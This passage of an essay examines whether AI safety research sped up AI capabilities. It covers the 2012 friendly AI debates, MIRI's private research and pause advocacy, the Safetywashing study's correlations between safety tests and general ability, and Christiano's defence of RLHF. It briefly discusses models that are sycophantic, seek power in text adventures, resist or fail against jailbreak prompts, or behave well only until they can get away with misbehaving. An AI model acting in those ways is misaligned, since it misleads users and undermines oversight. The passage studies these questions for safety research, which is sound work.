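Hassabis had been preparing for that meeting for a year, so he might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. But general AI was an unusual investment, and when so few people take an idea seriously, an introduction from one of them can make a large difference. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, says that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because doing so was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he considered it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more in. General AI was still far from mainstream elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start a project to build it.

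OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind. According to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, as reported by Windows Central, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever started it because they feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would use general AI to become a dictator. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to form Anthropic. If Kokotajlo is right, worry about who would control AI led more companies to compete to build it.

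Safety researchers also did some of the work that made these companies' systems more capable. Christiano had written several papers on the theory of friendly AI before he joined OpenAI, where he worked with Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and others on training models from human ratings, the method that produced the 2019 sign error. The work needed models that could understand what people told them. Irving recalled that the researchers had struggled to get models to follow instructions, and decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy within OpenAI. Ngo also quotes Amodei as saying in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Amodei went on to lead the training of GPT-3, which used 10,000 specialised chips.

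This closely resembles what Dai predicted in 2013. The researchers' safety problem seemed to depend on a capability problem, so they worked on that. A later project, WebGPT, let a model search the web. A senior researcher presented it as alignment work because looking things up might make models more honest, and several people who cared about alignment joined. The project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

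Irving moved to DeepMind, where the leading scientists had focused on agents in games and simulated worlds and paid little attention to language models. He persuaded them that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and a colleague started DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the company's work on training a chatbot from human ratings.

Anthropic followed a similar pattern. Its first paper described building a general-purpose assistant to use as a "laboratory for alignment", a system on which researchers could test ways to make AI helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that the researchers were creating an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

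People who worried about AI also funded companies developing it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first round, and his fund had earlier acquired about 1% of DeepMind. Dai declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

Attention and people seem to have influenced these companies much more than the institute's technical results did. Nobody is known to have used its decision theory to build a capable system, but Yudkowsky's introduction led to an investment, and Christiano, a talented researcher, moved to OpenAI. Safety researchers' technical work became important later, when they were working on language models inside the companies.

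People disagree about how much training on human ratings contributed to ChatGPT's effect. Christiano has argued that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained on human ratings to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned by imitation. But the smaller model probably had an advantage in this comparison, because it had been trained on the judgements of raters and raters also judged the results.

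Dai was therefore largely right that work on safety would lead people into capability work. But the researchers went directly from human values to language models, so the main route was not the one he described, from values through decision theory to logical uncertainty. Talent also came from outside the community. Sutskever was already known for his work on image recognition, and he and Alec Radford were mainly responsible for OpenAI's first GPT model.

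### Whether somebody else would have done it

None of this shows how much later capable AI would have arrived without the friendly AI community. Tallinn argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. He concedes that investors who cared about safety may have helped the company recruit at first. Ngo, despite his criticism, thinks large language models would probably have appeared even without OpenAI, because computing power was becoming so much cheaper.

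*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, objects to using this argument as an excuse. The company thinks that anyone who believes unaligned AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should demand much better evidence before speeding up progress.

The argument that someone else would soon do the work anyway is especially weak when those other people make the same argument. Suppose three laboratories could each release a chatbot within six months of one another, and nobody else could for three years. Whichever releases first can truthfully say it brought the technology forward by only six months. But if all three had held back, the technology would have arrived three years later. Ngo thinks something like this happened, since many of the likely competitors also employed researchers who said they were motivated by alignment,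 although nobody knows how far behind everyone else was.

Incentives make it hard for researchers to withhold ideas that would advance capabilities. In a reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague said that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed ways to make language models better at carrying out tasks, such as letting them write down intermediate steps. The group published nothing about these ideas because they would obviously have advanced capabilities. Kulveit said that researchers get almost no credit for such decisions, and that his group had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has since improved. A group that had pursued the ideas might have grown and become famous.

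Even if most researchers refuse to work on dangerous problems, those who accept may gain more money and recognition. Newcomers would then be more likely to learn from them, which would add to the slippery slope Dai describes.

### What safety researchers changed

Some people think it was fortunate that these companies led the field. One participant in a later discussion had expected general AI to come from finance or from large technology companies with no interest in the risks, and considered DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. Ngo complains that people who wanted to put safety ahead of capability often did the opposite and were not honest with themselves about it. He does not claim that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably work out the overall effect.

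Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, defended the research in a reply to Ngo. He agreed that much of it had sped up AI development by making AI more commercially valuable, but thought current systems could have been much worse. They could do a great deal of damage if they tried, but he thinks they mostly refrain. They also write out reasoning that people can monitor, and they can help with research whose results are hard to score. Marks thinks alignment can't be cleanly separated from capabilities, because studying either raises questions about the other. This is close to Dai's point about linked problems, but Marks takes it as a reason not to restrict which questions researchers may ask.

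Ngo accepted that many things had gone much better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Settling the matter would require knowing what companies would have built without these researchers. Any company selling a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing behaviour, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

There is more direct evidence that safety staff changed what their employers were willing to discuss. A person who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled, in another reply to Ngo, that the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about human extinction as alarmism from science fiction and to say that its AI would be safe by design. People inside the company spent months getting that advice changed, and the safety team could then publish more. The former employee said it had helped that Irving, who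 also pushed DeepMind towards large language models, and others had joined the company.

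## Stop, work in secret or publish

If nobody can separate the safe parts of friendly AI research from the dangerous parts, people have to decide what to do with all of it. Dai wanted researchers to stop for the time being, while Nesov wanted them to keep working in public and move to secrecy later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) eventually tried doing most of its research in private.

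### Immediate and eventual risk

Dai thought that friendly AI had only a tiny chance before people had whole brain emulation or more intelligent researchers. He therefore did not want to risk helping unfriendly AI arrive before then.

He proposed a temporary stop. People could resume once emulation or intelligence amplification arrived, or was so close that unfriendly AI was unlikely to come first. They could also resume if de novo AI proved much easier than the alternatives, because they would then have to attempt friendly AI directly.

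Nesov estimated the risk of never building friendly AI at 95% with early research and 97% without it. He cared about this eventual risk because a world that avoids catastrophe one year may still suffer one the next, whereas he expected a finished friendly AI to be a stable outcome.

Nesov gave no calculation for these figures, but a simple model shows how early research could improve the eventual odds while making the near future more dangerous. Suppose that without early research, the yearly chance is 0.97% for catastrophe and 0.03% for friendly AI. Whichever happens first is permanent, so the eventual chance of friendly AI is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97), or 3%. Suppose early research raises the yearly chances to 1.9% and 0.1%. The eventual chance of friendly AI then rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 1.9), or 5%, but so does the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years, from about 38% to about 60%.

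The yearly chances in this model never change, but Dai expected the odds to improve once emulation or amplification arrived. He objected that Nesov counted open research's effect on the direct route but ignored its effect on the other ways of winning. Nesov meant his figures as overall risk, so if they are right, the two-point gain already accounts for any harm to those other ways.

The following example, which neither of them gave, assumes that the two points cover only the direct route. Let s be the chance of winning once people reach the later stage, and d the number of percentage points by which early research lowers the chance of reaching it. The research adds two points to the overall chance of winning and subtracts s × d. If s is 20%, the research lowers the overall chance when d is more than ten.

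| Chance of winning at the later stage | Fall in the chance of reaching it that cancels the two-point gain |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100 points |
| 5% | 40 points |
| 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 4 points |

Nesov agreed that people should sacrifice the first attempt if it had only a tiny chance and the second had a much better one, but he thought the second had only a tiny chance too. His figures imply this, because the 3% chance of success without early research has to include any success after emulation. If people had a 20% chance of success at that stage, their chance of reaching it could be no more than 15%.

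Another participant told Nesov not to trade fairly predictable near-term losses for unpredictable later gains. He wanted all the research to stop until its supporters reached agreement with Dai and anyone else who had reservations, though he admitted he was reacting emotionally. The objection has some force, because the whole case for early research depends on a two-point difference between two guesses. Nesov could easily have been wrong by more than that, although Dai's "tiny" chance was also a guess.

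### Whether emulation makes the race fairer

Nesov agreed that emulation would help greatly if people who cared about friendliness controlled it, because they could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem. An emulation running two thousand times as fast as a human would do a thousand years of thinking in six months. He expected researchers to have only about 50 to 80 years before emulation, and 150 at most.

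But ordinary AI researchers could use emulations too. If everyone thinks two thousand times as fast, unfriendly AI still comes first, and much sooner. To prevent this, friendly AI researchers would need more emulations than all other AI projects combined. Nesov thought this was no more likely than solving friendly AI before emulation.

Dai thought the friendly side would have a better chance in a race to emulation because both sides would be trying to get the same technology. Before emulation, the friendly side needs a large advantage in researchers and computers because its problem is harder. In the race to emulation, it might need only a small lead, which it could turn into a large lead in thinking time. At the speed in the example, a six-month lead would give it a thousand years of thinking time.

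The winner would not have to start as a friendly AI group. Dai asked what a group that already dominated emulation would gain from general AI. The group could take a long time to think and might decide that friendly AI was the best way forward. Nesov replied that the group would have no strong reason to hurry except "natural stupidity". He took this as an argument for developing enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

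Dai's argument is strongest if one group gets well ahead and stays there. If several groups developed emulation within weeks of one another, the group that cared about friendliness would again have a harder problem than the others and little extra time to solve it.

Since nobody knew how hard general AI was, Nesov saw early research as a gamble worth taking. If general AI is easy, it will probably arrive before emulation, so early work is the only chance. If it is very hard, friendly AI is very hard too, and people will have to rely on the later stage. Early research would probably achieve little in that case, but it might also do little harm, because a few papers would not bring such a distant goal much closer. The gamble is most dangerous if general AI and emulation are about equally far away, since a little research could then decide which comes first.

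### Waiting for more intelligent people

In 2011 Dai argued that humans seemed barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. Friendly AI is harder, so he thought it would be surprising if the same intelligence were enough for both. He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. He thought that if this plan went wrong, human values would be more likely to have at least some influence on the future than if an AI project failed.

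Yudkowsky had already argued against waiting. If AI is much harder than enhancing people, the enhanced people will arrive first anyway, and early work on friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, "the wait could be fatal". He thought deliberately not working on friendly AI could help only in a small range of cases between these extremes. He compared creating AI to building a Boeing 747, and enhancing people to inflating a bird to the size of one. He was also unsure that people should want enhancement first, because it had its own dangers. He was not very confident in any of this, and said he might change jobs if someone found a safer and easier technique that was powerful enough.

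Dai answered that early work might not be harmless. If unfriendly AI is about as difficult as enhancement and friendly AI is much harder, a failed attempt at friendly AI takes resources from enhancement and helps unfriendly AI arrive first. The range of cases that Yudkowsky considered small is therefore larger if friendly AI research is dual-use.

In 2013, Muehlhauser doubted that friendly AI needed people with an IQ above 200. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against unfriendly AI. If they failed, he thought it would probably be because they lacked rationality or philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that either reliably improves with IQ above about 140. Intelligence amplification would also speed up science in general, which he leaned towards thinking was bad for friendly AI.

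Amplification would favour friendly AI if friendly AI researchers alone had the technique, but Muehlhauser thought this would be very hard to arrange. He imagined one exception, a treatment with a 10% chance of causing cancer. The most devoted people might accept it while most AI researchers refused.

One reader thought Muehlhauser should instead have asked how often a team that believes it has built a friendly AI would be right. Ordinary people might eventually solve the problem, but they may have only one attempt, and more intelligent people might be less likely to miss a vital detail. This seems a better argument for amplification than one based on a minimum IQ, because nobody has to know what the minimum is.

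The subject came up again in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai's look back at his arguments with the institute. One participant pointed out that existing geniuses mostly don't work on friendly AI and have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same end sooner. He did not see much connection between intelligence and taking the risk from AI seriously, and a few thousand geniuses would not replace the executives and politicians who make the decisions. Parents could perhaps select for personality too, but he saw no reason to expect more children who would reduce the risk than children who would grow up to run AI companies.

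This objection is strong against amplification by itself but weaker against Dai's full proposal, which also included delaying AI. If people delay AI until the new researchers are ready, those researchers can study friendliness without competing against equally improved AI developers, but the proposal then depends mostly on the delay.

Yudkowsky later stopped believing that the present civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, according to remarks a reader quoted in the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy update. "You'd need intelligence augmentation first," he wrote, because he thought academic institutions could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. According to MIRI (2024), he and Soares thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability.

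Dai, who had argued for amplification first, saw a problem with how Yudkowsky now made his case. If institutions can't tell whether alignment work is any good, policymakers can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right that alignment is hard, so Dai wanted MIRI to use other arguments for slowing AI as well. Another reader thought alignment might still be solvable within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions, and recalled that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it.

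### Open first, closed later

Dai doubted that working in secret would avoid the choice between stopping and helping everyone, because keeping secrets is very hard and secrecy reduces the benefits of the work. Even secret research on decision theory might do more harm than good, and he thought his time might be better spent on strategy and metaphilosophy.

Nesov thought secrecy would eventually be necessary but was premature in 2012, because the community was too weak to close itself off and its ideas were too feeble to be dangerous. A closed project would probably never start without an open one to develop the basic theory and attract talented young mathematicians. The open project would also help people judge when they understood enough to start building in private.

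Besides the danger that open research would gain too much momentum to stop, Dai saw an unstated assumption in this plan, that somebody would eventually try to build a friendly AI without enhanced humans. If people decided never to try, there would be no closed project for the open research to prepare. Nesov wanted to put off that decision for as long as waiting did not do too much harm.

Yudkowsky preferred a small closed team, which Muehlhauser called "basement-style". In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, he gave a technical reason for doubting that published results would make a careless project safe. A team that designs for friendliness from the start can leave many parts of its system flexible, because it knows which parts have to be rigorous. He was much more pessimistic about adding friendliness to a large system already built another way, though a few of its parts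 might be reusable. If he was right, published work would do little to make careless developers' systems safer, so keeping it secret would sacrifice less safety.

A small closed team would find it harder to check its own work. Dai later compared such a team with cryptographers, who publish proofs that their systems are secure so that everyone can look for mistakes. Some of these systems still turned out to be insecure years later because a proof relied on a false assumption. Friendly AI is a harder and less well understood problem, and a team that wants speed and secrecy would have far fewer people checking its work. Another participant replied that experts can build systems that are probably quite secure, even though many people wrongly trust the systems they build. But outsiders have no good way to tell which kind of people a small, secret team contains.

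### MIRI's private research

MIRI followed roughly the order Nesov had recommended. It published its theoretical work for several years and started new lines of research in 2017. Nate Soares then announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

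MIRI had worried about publication before. In a passage Soares quoted, Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the result involved no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether new results would be safe to publish. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with upper and lower bounds. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method helps engineers keep errors within known limits but doesn't make calculations faster. If a theory of alignment were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should give it to everyone.

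The other comparison was probability theory. A programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but the people who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily. A theory of alignment might similarly lead to new kinds of AI, and this might not be clear for five or ten years. In the model of the race, *b* would be zero in the first case and positive in the second, and Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which case applied.

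His second reason, which had less to do with outsiders, was that MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at the institute's closed retreats. Secrecy let them have an idea first and decide later whether to release it. It also let them spend less time explaining half-finished work that few outsiders wanted.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback, raise money and work with people elsewhere. Other people might also waste time rediscovering its results. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

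The MIRI project Soares had been most excited about was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by the usual methods. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Progress was too slow given how soon they expected general AI. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

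Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since MIRI's open research did not solve alignment either and work this ambitious usually fails. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others, because outsiders could not study the details and suggest which of Soares's three explanations was right. The case also does not settle Dai's doubt about keeping secrets, since rivals had little reason to steal a theory that did not yet work.

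Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* describes how secrecy can break down in a project whose members only half believe in it. Everyone agrees that some ideas should stay private, but somebody always argues that someone else will publish them anyway. Under MIRI's policy, by contrast, a result stayed private unless somebody made a case for releasing it.

MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default at the end of 2020, although it published some theory, including work on infra-Bayesianism. It said nothing about the policy in its 2024 strategy update, but by then secrecy mattered much less to its plans because it had made public communication and government policy higher priorities than research. It later parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the older theoretical work.

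### Whether Dai's conditions have been met

Dai's first two conditions depend on emulation or amplification being available now or soon. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, one reader thought uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. Another cited two prediction markets. Trading on one implied that uploading was the most likely way for general AI to go well, while forecasters on the other thought uploading was very unlikely to arrive before general AI. These opinions were informal, and the technology could advance unexpectedly.

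Money can't remove the delay in embryo selection, because a child conceived in 2026 would not be an adult researcher until the late 2040s. A treatment for living adults could work sooner, if anyone found one that was powerful enough.

De novo AI has advanced much faster than people generally expected in 2012, and models can now do some safety research by themselves. Dai's third condition, that de novo AI prove much easier than the alternatives, therefore seems close to being met, if it has not been already. Nesov's gamble leads to the same advice, because he thought early work mattered most if general AI was easy.

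But this doesn't make decision theory the obvious thing to resume, since developers built today's systems without it. Soares had similarly argued that if ordinary machine learning was already close to general AI, MIRI's private theoretical research had little time to influence capabilities and would mostly be valuable for helping people understand the systems that others were building.

Dai's third condition also assumed that people would have "no choice" but to build friendly AI directly. He now favours pausing AI development instead.

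### Slowing AI as a whole

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky had proposed, as a minimum, an indefinite moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. If governments won't yet agree to stop, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was still discussing an international agreement in May 2026, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

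Others want to slow AI down without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors had proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Kokotajlo said the delay would give society more time to prepare and solve problems.

A researcher who pushes selectively, as Dai originally advised, tries to choose topics with a large *a* and a small *b*. The researcher can begin without anyone's permission, but has to predict who will use each result, and everyone else's work on capabilities continues. A moratorium instead reduces r_U, the speed of work on unfriendly AI, whatever safety researchers are studying. No one has to decide whether logical uncertainty is dual-use, but rival governments have to cooperate and detect cheating. Tomasik warned that if only the careful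 developers slow down, the careless ones may take the lead.

The delay also has to be long enough for something to change. At the rates in Dai's example, a ten-year pause would add only ten of the 2,000 units that friendly AI needs. A pause would help much more if people used it to improve those rates, for instance by training more safety researchers or developing amplification.

Soares has proposed using a pause to work on emulation or enhancement instead of de novo AI. He thinks this would also make regulation easier, because officials would find it very hard to decide when advanced AI was safe enough to continue, whereas emulation and enhancement are less risky and their success is easier to recognise. One reader of the 2024 update wanted people to start building the field of uploading immediately, so that trained researchers would be ready if a pause turned out to be short.

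Another reader doubted that uploads would be safe, because even a very kind person might accidentally destroy humanity after millions of subjective years with superhuman powers. Others suggested uploading many people and improving them slowly, so that none of them became too powerful. The sceptic still preferred uploads to AI trained by machine learning, but strongly preferred a moratorium to either.

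Some people thought MIRI's change of direction was a mistake. One critic expected it to have little political influence but to discourage people from doing technical research. Another commentator argued that even very successful regulation only buys time, and that the solution must eventually come from technical work. One reader was surprised when MIRI let its Agent Foundations team go, because a pause is useful only if somebody works on the unsolved problems while it lasts.

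Those researchers would still have to choose their topics carefully. A moratorium on large training runs leaves people free to do theory, and a theoretical discovery could let someone train a dangerous system with much less computing power. The training run might then be too small for the agreement to cover, and governments would have to lower the limit or find another way to detect such runs.

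## How far safety and capability overlap in present-day research

In 2012 Dai could only argue about which topics would help unfriendly AI, because nobody had a system to test the results on. Researchers can now apply a safety method to a model and check whether the model also gets better at other things.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers routinely check whether their methods also make models more capable in general. They call such a gain a "capabilities externality". A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it may also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it. A method that improves both safety and general capability therefore has an unclear effect on total risk.

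In their test, a researcher first measures how much a method improves a safety goal, such as noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data, and then checks whether it also improves things that usually go with general ability, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary pictures or scores in video games. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability. More cautious researchers can also require it to leave general ability roughly unchanged.

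In the race model, the cautious version requires *b* to be close to zero. The ordinary version allows some *b* if *a* is large enough, but it doesn't specify how large, and nobody knows how to convert scores on safety and reasoning tests into the model's units of work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to several topics. More accurate image models tend to be better at noticing unusual pictures, but some methods improve this skill without improving accuracy, so those methods pass the test. Truthfulness combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies). Accuracy is an ordinary capability, so they recommended working on honesty and calibration. They were also wary of training models to satisfy users, because users prefer intelligent assistants. They suggested instead teaching models about lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge, which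 is close to Dai's choice of ethics as a safe topic.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the problems those models will have. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that others will build such models anyway, and that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on.

The test is useful for a method that somebody can run on a model, but it doesn't account for what other people might later do with an idea. Logical induction would have passed easily because it had no effect on any existing model, but Dai worried that people might one day build something with it.

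### The safetywashing study

A company can also raise a safety score without doing any safety research, just by training a bigger model, if the score depends mostly on general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives that name to presenting such gains as progress in safety, and measures how many common safety tests make this possible.

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
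2. They rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the spread was the same for every test.
3. They found the weighting of the 12 tests that separated the models most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's general ability is then the sum of w × z over the tests, where z is its rescaled score on a test and w is that test's weight.
4. They ranked the models by general ability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

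The single ability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models on the 12 tests, so it was a reasonable summary. The average correlation between pairs of ability tests was 0.68. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.8. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They scored every safety test so that higher numbers meant safer models.

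| What the test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long passages (QuALITY, used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Avoiding bias in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
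| Being as confident as its record justifies (calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting prompts written to get round its safeguards (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers (a sycophancy test) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for making weapons (three tests) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked the models' ability. Using training compute in place of ability gave similar results for the 21 models whose compute the researchers could estimate. The weapons result is almost inevitable, because a model that knows more biology and chemistry usually knows more of the dangerous parts too.

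Small changes in a test can greatly affect how closely its results track accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error. Suppose one model is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score adds p(1 − p) to the squared calibration error, where p is how often the model is right, so the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better). A company that reported the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

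Ren and colleagues concluded that people can't reliably tell by argument which safety topics are separate from capability. For almost every topic, they listed plausible arguments on both sides, and two tests of the same topic often gave different measurements. This criticism applies to how Dai and Nesov argued in 2012, although Dai and Nesov had no models to measure.

### Knowing ethics and acting on it

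The correlation of 0.82 in the ETHICS result, about as high as the one between the two mathematics exams, mainly shows that knowledge of ordinary morality comes with general ability. A model that gets better at interpreting what people write will also get better at interpreting what they write about promises and cruelty. The result does little to undermine Dai's view that ethics is a single-use topic, because his claim was about whether progress in ethics leads to more capable AI, which the study did not test. Dai was also thinking of questions that philosophers have not settled, whereas the questions in ETHICS have answers that most people already accept.

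The result is worse for *a* than for *b*. If models learn ordinary morality anyway as they become more capable, research that teaches it to them adds little to friendly AI. Hendrycks, who helped create ETHICS, also co-authored a study that found it open to safetywashing.

The behavioural tests gave the opposite result. More capable models scored higher on moral knowledge, but they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and did slightly worse in the text adventures, where a player can gain power by harming others. The sycophancy result was almost the same for base models, which have had no training as assistants, so assistant training can't be the whole explanation.

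This fits the old point that an AI can know what people value without wanting it. The experiments by Betley and colleagues on insecure code are more direct evidence, because they changed a model's behavior through training instead of comparing different models.

However, Ren and colleagues warned against assuming that every test of behaviour is separate from ability. Models that are better at decision theory also tend to reject causal decision theory more, which supports the warning by showing that a preference can be as closely tied to ability as knowledge is.

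### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation across models describes a test and doesn't show whether a particular safety method also improves capabilities. Suppose a method raises every model's ETHICS score by ten points and changes nothing else. Each model keeps its place in both rankings, so the correlation stays at exactly 0.82, even though the method has no capability externality. Similarly, if a method for resisting hostile prompts also made every model much more capable by the same amount, the correlation for that test would stay low despite the large externality.

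Measuring the effect of research requires comparing the same model with and without a given method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Ren and colleagues considered a similar rule, that researchers should always hold the model constant when they compare safety methods. They thought it would be too weak by itself, because people tend to drop such rules once a score becomes popular. They recommended reporting every safety test's correlation with capability and designing tests on which a bigger model doesn't automatically do better.

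The correlations may also partly reflect company budgets, since a company that can afford more computing power can also afford more safety training. Its models may then do well on both kinds of test for different reasons. With only 26 models, some from the same families, the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance. Even if two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would be at least 0.39 in either direction about one time in twenty.

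The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI, a set of questions designed to trick the language models of its day, may once have measured something separate from ability, but by 2024 its correlation with ability was 0.82. They advised researchers to repeat the measurements as training methods change, so the sycophancy figure may not hold for the models of 2026.

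Safety researchers can still use the study to choose problems. If a safety property improves as models get bigger, developers will probably get it without help, so researchers can work on something that stays bad or gets worse. This judgement covers *a* and who else would do the work, but not *b*, which depends on how people use a result after its publication.

### Training on human feedback

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This is the training on human ratings during which the 2019 sign error occurred. Companies adopted RLHF to build chatbots, which makes it the clearest case of safety research with a commercial use.

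Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it to act in ways they judged good. He expected a basic version to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and because an AI might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought human ratings were too expensive to use, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could see how it failed and build better methods on it. One such method was debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge.

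He made a "wild guess" that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He estimated his effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress during that period, which might bring powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

He also doubted that holding back would have gained much useful time. If models had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and investment would have risen more suddenly once they recognized what the models could do. He expected most useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so he valued an early week less than a late one. This conflicts with Soares's argument about serial problems, for which an early week is worth as much as a late one.

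One critic in the comments thought Christiano had greatly underestimated the effect. The critic estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of its impact to human feedback. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but the critic explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that, but the two still disagreed about how much time it represented.

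| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | How much sooner general AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on human feedback and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A lasting 2–5% rise in investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT, for any reason | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT, for any reason | 8–16 weeks |

The critic's estimate was higher mainly because he thought the new money would target general AI more directly than most investment does, and would speed it up three to five times as much. He also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft, two companies he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories.

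Even the largest figure is small compared with the effects that Dai and Yudkowsky discussed. If there is a 1% chance each year of some other rescue, losing one week lowers the chance of a rescue by about 0.02 percentage points, and losing 16 weeks lowers it by about 0.3. On those assumptions, human feedback was worthwhile if it made a good outcome even half a percentage point more likely. The size of the benefit therefore matters more than the exact number of weeks, but nobody in the discussion estimated the benefit.

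Christiano conceded that debate and similar methods, which he had expected to start working on fairly small models, seemed to need models roughly a hundred times larger. The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that he could have waited for somebody else to develop training with human feedback, and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. He thought there was a stronger case that people worried about safety had done harm by helping to train language models at all.

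The commenters had some evidence about how human feedback affected ChatGPT's appeal, but it was hard to interpret. Christiano said that comparisons showed only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with reinforcement learning. His critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was hostile to some users. If Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation, as one commenter guessed, human feedback might be what makes a chatbot good enough to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

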